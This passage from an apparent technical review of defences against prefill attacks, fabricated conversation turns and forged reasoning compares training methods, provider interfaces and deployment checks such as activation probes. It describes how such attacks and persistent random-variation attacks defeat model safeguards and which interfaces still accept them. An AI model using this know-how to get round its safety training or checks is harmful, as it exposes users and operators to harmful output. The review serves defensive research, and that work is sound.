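The researchers also overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the reply. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they inserted a decision to comply, the untrained models mostly produced harmful replies but the trained ones remained much safer, so the training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

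In a harder test, the researchers inserted a decision to refuse, followed by the opening of a genuine harmful answer. A few tokens of that opening removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama resisted short openings well, and its resistance fell gradually as they grew longer. The trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained version, and hardly any better with longer openings. The researchers designed ShallowDefend to protect against attackers who control only the user's messages, so they treat this result as a limit of its protection. The result makes ShallowDefend a poor choice as the only safeguard for an open-weight model.

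### New attacks and persistent attackers

Training against one kind of planted reasoning gives only partial protection against others. Zhou and colleagues tested two models on H-CoT, an attack on reasoning that was not in the training data. Before training, both models gave safe answers to 16% of the requests. RECAP raised this to 50% on the 8B model and 56% on the 14B model. SARA's extra reward for reasoning made almost no difference, with safe answers at 52% and 56%. About half of the attacks still succeeded after either kind of training.

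Most of the prefill tests used fixed openings. Coalson and Hong took theirs from an existing benchmark, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* used 50 prepared pairs. The training in that paper covered all 23 kinds of opening from the FAR.AI study, so the test pairs were new, but their general approach may have resembled the training examples. A stricter test would leave whole kinds of opening out of the training and let an attacker search for new openings against the trained model.

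Coalson and Hong also tested persistent attackers who work through the user's message. In one test, software tried up to 7,200 versions of each request, making random changes such as shuffling letters or changing capitalization.

| Model | No extra training | Recovery training | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 98% | 58% | 14% |
| Gemma2-2B | 82% | 12% | 12% |

With recovery training, Llama2-7B had refused every plain request when asked once, yet the random changes eventually succeeded on 58% of requests.

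People who adapt to a model's replies are harder to defend against than scripts. *ShallowDefend* includes a test based on conversations that human attackers wrote. After training with the rule-based reward, Llama still gave unsafe replies in 41.5% of these conversations and Qwen in 24.8%, far more than on the automated tests. These rates understate the problem because the test replays conversations written for other models, so the attackers could not adapt to the model being tested.

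ShallowDefend's training also omits fabricated turns. The model writes all its own earlier replies in the training conversations, so it never has to deal with an answer it did not give. Miao and colleagues proposed a remedy, but it remains untested.

### Comparing training methods and comparing models

Comparing released models reveals little about which training method works. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests with planted reasoning, while the 14B DeepSeek-R1 model did so for 53.7%. The two models have different developers, architectures, training data and safety training, any of which could explain the gap. Model size is not a reliable explanation, since larger models in the FAR.AI study were not consistently safer.

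Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting from one model and changing only the training, and found that some safety training made the model easier to attack. They fine-tuned the 8B DeepSeek-R1 model with three methods that train it to imitate examples of safe reasoning. On ordinary harmful requests, its final answers were about as safe as before. But when an attacker supplied the start of the reasoning, the share of responses whose reasoning turned away from the harm fell from 53.4% to between 23.6% and 35.5%. With two of the three methods, the share of safe final answers also fell, from 87.9% to about 81%.

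On the 14B model, the same two methods improved safety by about 20 points on ordinary requests but by less than 10 under attack. In either case, a test without planted reasoning would not have shown how much the training protected against it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because two of the three methods used some or all of their own training data.

Even with the same model and data, unsuitable settings can make a good method look useless. *ShallowDefend* retrained four rival defences on its own conversations. The published settings worked on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-8B all four left the model scoring about the same as before training. After changes to learning rates, training data or the scale of the rewards, one of the four went from 46.1% safe replies to 85.7%. With the original settings, the paper's own method would have appeared to lead by more than 45 points instead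 of about 8.

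## What to restrict or check when a model is deployed

When a visitor types a question on the library's website, the text goes through the library's software and then the model provider's interface before it reaches the model. The library and the provider can each check or block messages at their own stage. These controls only stop attackers whose messages must pass through them, so an operator should first list who can write to the model and in which role.

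### Which interfaces still accept a prefill

An interface can block prefills by refusing any request that ends with a partly written answer. Anthropic once recommended prefills and extended them to tool use as late as January 2025. According to its *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onwards now return an error if a request includes a prefill, while earlier models still accept them. The *Claude Platform release notes* show that Claude Opus 4.6 launched without the feature on 5 February 2026, Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

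Few of the earlier models are left. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to retire on 30 November, and a week before that it told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would follow. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as active. Cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates, so they may still offer an older model.

For other providers, the table relies on tests published in 2026 by Brůna and colleagues and by Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro.

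| Interface | What happens to a supplied opening | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 and later | Returns an error | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3, Google's native interface | Does not accept it | Brůna and colleagues |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible interface | Continues it | Brůna and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 | Continues it, and accepts supplied reasoning | Brůna and colleagues |
| OpenAI | Ignores it and writes a fresh answer | Brůna and colleagues |
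| Amazon Bedrock (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1) | Returns an error | Do |
| Microsoft Azure (GPT-4o) | Accepts the message | Do |
| Self-hosted servers (Ollama, vLLM, TGI) | Accept it by default | Do |

An operator should test every interface it has enabled. Google, for example, has two, and Brůna and colleagues used the OpenAI-compatible one for their successful attacks on Gemini. They reported the problem to the affected providers on 20 May 2026, so the behaviour may have changed since.

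Anthropic says it dropped prefills because its models now follow instructions well enough that most uses don't need them. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do gave a safety reason for not offering them: prefilling "gets around some of our policy/safety training".

Refusing prefills still leaves other ways to control how an answer begins. Brůna and colleagues list three: a system message that forces the form of the answer, a series of examples that sets up a pattern, and a setting that raises the probability of chosen tokens. An operator that lets users change any of these should test them too.

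### What developers lose and what replaces it

Anthropic's guide lists the main uses of prefills and a replacement for each:

| Former use | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or another format | Structured outputs, or an instruction with retries |
| Choosing from a set of labels | A schema or tool that lists the permitted labels |
| Skipping an introduction | A system instruction, plus software that deletes any introduction left over |
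| Resuming an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks for the rest |
| Repeating context in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn, a tool or a summary of earlier turns |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request |

Structured outputs make a reply match a schema, a description of the fields it must contain. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced their beta on 14 November 2025. They left beta on 29 January 2026, a week before the release of the first Claude model without prefills. They work better than prefills for data formats, because prefilling an opening bracket only encourages valid JSON. But the schema still influences how the reply begins, so an operator that accepts schemas from users should check whether fixed text in a schema can act like a prefill.

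Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that these models also reject requests that force a tool call, which was another way to get a fixed format. Developers can instead name the tool in an instruction and require any call to match the tool's schema. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use structured outputs on Claude Fable models, so they have to rely on the instruction alone.

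An attacker could also misuse the method that replaces prefills for resuming a cut-off answer, by typing a message that claims the model's last answer was cut off and quotes an invented ending. Like asking the model to begin with a particular opening, this is weaker than a prefill but works through any text box.

### Trend Micro's test

Do's results come from a vendor, Trend Micro, which sells the scanner used in the test. The scanner used 14 kinds of attack to try to make models write malicious code or reveal their system messages. Do counts 420 attempts per model, but the article describes 30 prompts for each of the two goals, which would make 840 attempts across the 14 kinds of attack. The article also mentions 11 models but gives results for ten.

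| Model | Service | Accepted prefill? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | Yes | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Self-hosted | Yes | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-hosted | Yes | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Self-hosted | Yes | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
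| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |

The three zeros result from the interfaces, so they don't measure how well the models resist the attack. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% because Bedrock rejected every request, but supplied openings usually worked when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran the same model themselves. OpenAI's own interface does not continue a supplied answer, but Azure accepted one for GPT-4o.

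However, an interface may accept a message without having the model continue it. In the GPT-4o example that Do prints, the supplied text opens a JSON object and the model's reply opens a new one. This suggests that the model treated the supplied text as an earlier turn and started again, which would make the attack a fabricated turn. This behavior may also help explain why the two models on Azure did so well.

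The success rates are a poor measure of how vulnerable each model is. They average over all 14 kinds of attack, so they understate the risk from someone who tries every kind on the same request. The paper reports no baseline of plain requests, and in the GPT-4o success the model wrote a textbook demonstration of a web security flaw, using a script that only displays a message. A safe model might write that without any attack. The most effective attacks combined a prefill with an invented earlier agreement to help, so the test does not isolate the effect of the prefill.

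Do recommends rejecting any request whose last message has the assistant's role. The comparison between interfaces supports this advice, because the check stops a prefill before the model can respond to it. Administrators of self-hosted servers have to add the check themselves. If the server also accepts raw text instead of separate messages, they need to block that too, because it has no message order to check. Do also advises operators to keep testing models with prefills even if the interface blocks them, since a change of settings or provider can allow them again.

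### Checking where messages came from

A check on message order looks only at the last message's role, so software can satisfy it without removing the supplied text. For example, Agno, a framework for building AI agents, automatically adds a user message when a conversation for a newer Claude model ends with assistant text (Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). This keeps older programs working, but it also lets a prefill that would have been blocked reach the model as a fabricated assistant turn.

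An operator has to control the conversation history to block fabricated turns. The library's software can store each conversation on its own server and accept only a session number and one new message from the visitor's browser. The server then discards any extra messages the visitor sends in the assistant's name.

Anthropic began offering message threads, which are conversations stored on its own servers, in beta on 2 November 2026. Each later request sends only the new messages, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Anthropic presents threads as a way to make requests smaller and faster. Threads do not replace the library's own record, because the library's software still selects the messages to send and could pass on ones that a visitor invented.

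Another Anthropic feature detects some edits to the conversation history. Newer Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the caller sends back with later requests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the system message, tools and messages before each block have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, the interface returns an error. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

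Anthropic introduced this check to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output. The check gives only partial protection against fabricated turns. A developer can set the interface to drop the affected blocks, and it then accepts the edited history. The check presumably has nothing to compare when an invented history contains no reasoning blocks, and Anthropic still accepts assistant messages before the last turn.

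Operators should also remove fake role markers from user messages, retrieved pages and tool results. According to Damianakis and Psounis, vendors' documents give retrieved pages and tool results no authority, and the same goes for text quoted inside a user's message. Removing the markers stops such text from becoming a separate turn, but the model can still read and follow it, as *Response Attack* showed for dialogues without role labels.

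### Checking the reply

A procedure supplied in a prompt can look like routine work, so an operator needs to check the reply as well as the request. Anthropic's safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5 check both, and can stop a reply while the model is writing it. An optional setting sends refused requests to a second model. An operator that turns this on should test the second model with the same attacks.

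A provider's classifier looks for dangerous content and is not designed to block the ending of a mystery novel. The library therefore needs its own check, which compares the whole reply with the ending in its catalogue. Matching exact words would not be enough, because a visitor could ask for the ending in another language or as marks for a quiz. The check also has to finish before the website displays any text, because a visitor who sees the reply word by word may read the ending before the software blocks it.

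### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, propose a check that uses the model's own safety training partway through an answer. It relies on the assistant header, the short run of markers between the user's message and the model's reply. In refusal training, refusals come straight after this header. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse. After a harmful opening,

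P(refusal | x, answer so far)

is usually low, but in a well-aligned model

P(refusal | x, answer so far, header)

is high. The answer so far also gives the model more evidence of harm than the request alone, which may look innocent.

The method has two versions. The first, called rethinking, needs no training. The software pauses at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, inserts the header into a copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

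The second version inserts the header but generates no text. A linear probe reads the model's activation h at the header and calculates

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where w and b are values learned from examples. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. On new examples it was more than 99.5% accurate across several families of model. Probes that read the last token of the answer instead did consistently worse, so the header itself seems to bring out the signal.

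To test the method on long openings, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and they used up to the first 2,500 tokens of each as openings for other models. On AdvBench, a 25-token opening cut the undefended models' refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. With the probe, the refusal rate stayed close to 100% at every length on all the open-weight models tested.

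The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column averages four benchmarks, and the last uses harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Defence | Refusals after a 500-token harmful opening | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 55.6% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 87.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (separate classifier) | 93.4% | 1.3% |
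| Granite Guardian 3.3 (separate classifier) | 98.0% | 8.6% |
| Linear probe | 99.9% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the first two rows count the model's own refusals, while the others count only what the added check flagged. Gemma with the probe would presumably still needlessly refuse about 14% of these requests. The middle column may also make the undefended model look slightly worse than it is, since the researchers looked for refusal phrases only in its next 50 tokens.

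Separate classifiers did almost as well as the probe, so the probe's main advantage is that it uses less time and memory. For a 10,000-token reply, a separate classifier needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB of memory. The probe needed about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 MB at any length. Checking a 2,000-token reply every 100 tokens would therefore add about half a second. Rethinking adds more overhead, because the model may generate up to 20 extra tokens for every 100.

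The probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token openings after 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The effect of recovery training wore off much faster, with refusals falling from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps. An operator that fine-tunes its own model should therefore repeat its prefill tests afterwards.

The model can output some harmful text between checks, and a single sentence is enough to reveal how a novel ends. The probe has learned to recognise harmful content, so it would probably not flag the ending. The tests used harmful openings written in advance, so they do not measure how often the probe would fail against someone who searched for text it misses.

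The probe requires access to the model's activations. Rethinking does not, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% with 500-token openings. The undefended model's rate had fallen below 25% with only 100 tokens. But rethinking has to resume from a partly written answer, which an interface that blocks prefills does not normally allow, so the provider of such a service would probably have to run the method itself.

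### What remains open

These controls are all in the software around the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The only defense left is the model's training, which seldom held against every opening in the FAR.AI study and which the attacker can change by fine-tuning. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still block prefills because it controls the server, as Amazon did for Llama on Bedrock.

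On a closed service, requested openings, supplied procedures, invented dialogues and forged reasoning can all arrive as ordinary user text, which the interface cannot block without shutting out users altogether. Damianakis and Psounis write that researchers now broadly think prompt injection can be contained but not solved, and that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly since late 2025.

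An operator can still limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. The library could keep endings out of the catalogue text that its assistant reads, although the model may know famous ones from its training. Agents also need limits on their actions. Damianakis and Psounis report that practitioners work on the assumption that no model behaviour makes an agent safe if it has private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out.

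Anthropic restricts one such route for stolen data. Since 7 October 2026, agents on its managed service can fetch a web address only if it has already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. An address that appears only in Claude's own output does not count, so an attacker cannot get the agent to make up an address for sending stolen data and then visit it.

The table matches each route to its main controls:

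| Route | Main controls | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Refuse requests that end with assistant text | Older models, compatibility interfaces and other settings that control the opening |
| Fabricated turn sent as a separate message | Keep the history on the operator's server | Callers with direct access to an interface that accepts earlier assistant messages |
| Fabricated turn typed as text | Remove role markers and check the reply | Invented dialogues that need no markers |
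| Forged reasoning | Do not let callers edit the reasoning, and check the reply | Imitation reasoning in user messages or retrieved pages |
| Requested opening | Safety training and a check on the reply | Any user can try it, as often as the service allows |
| Supplied procedure | Check the reply for the protected content | Disguised or partial answers that the check does not recognise |
| Any route on a model the attacker runs | Safety training only | The attacker can remove every other control and retrain the model |
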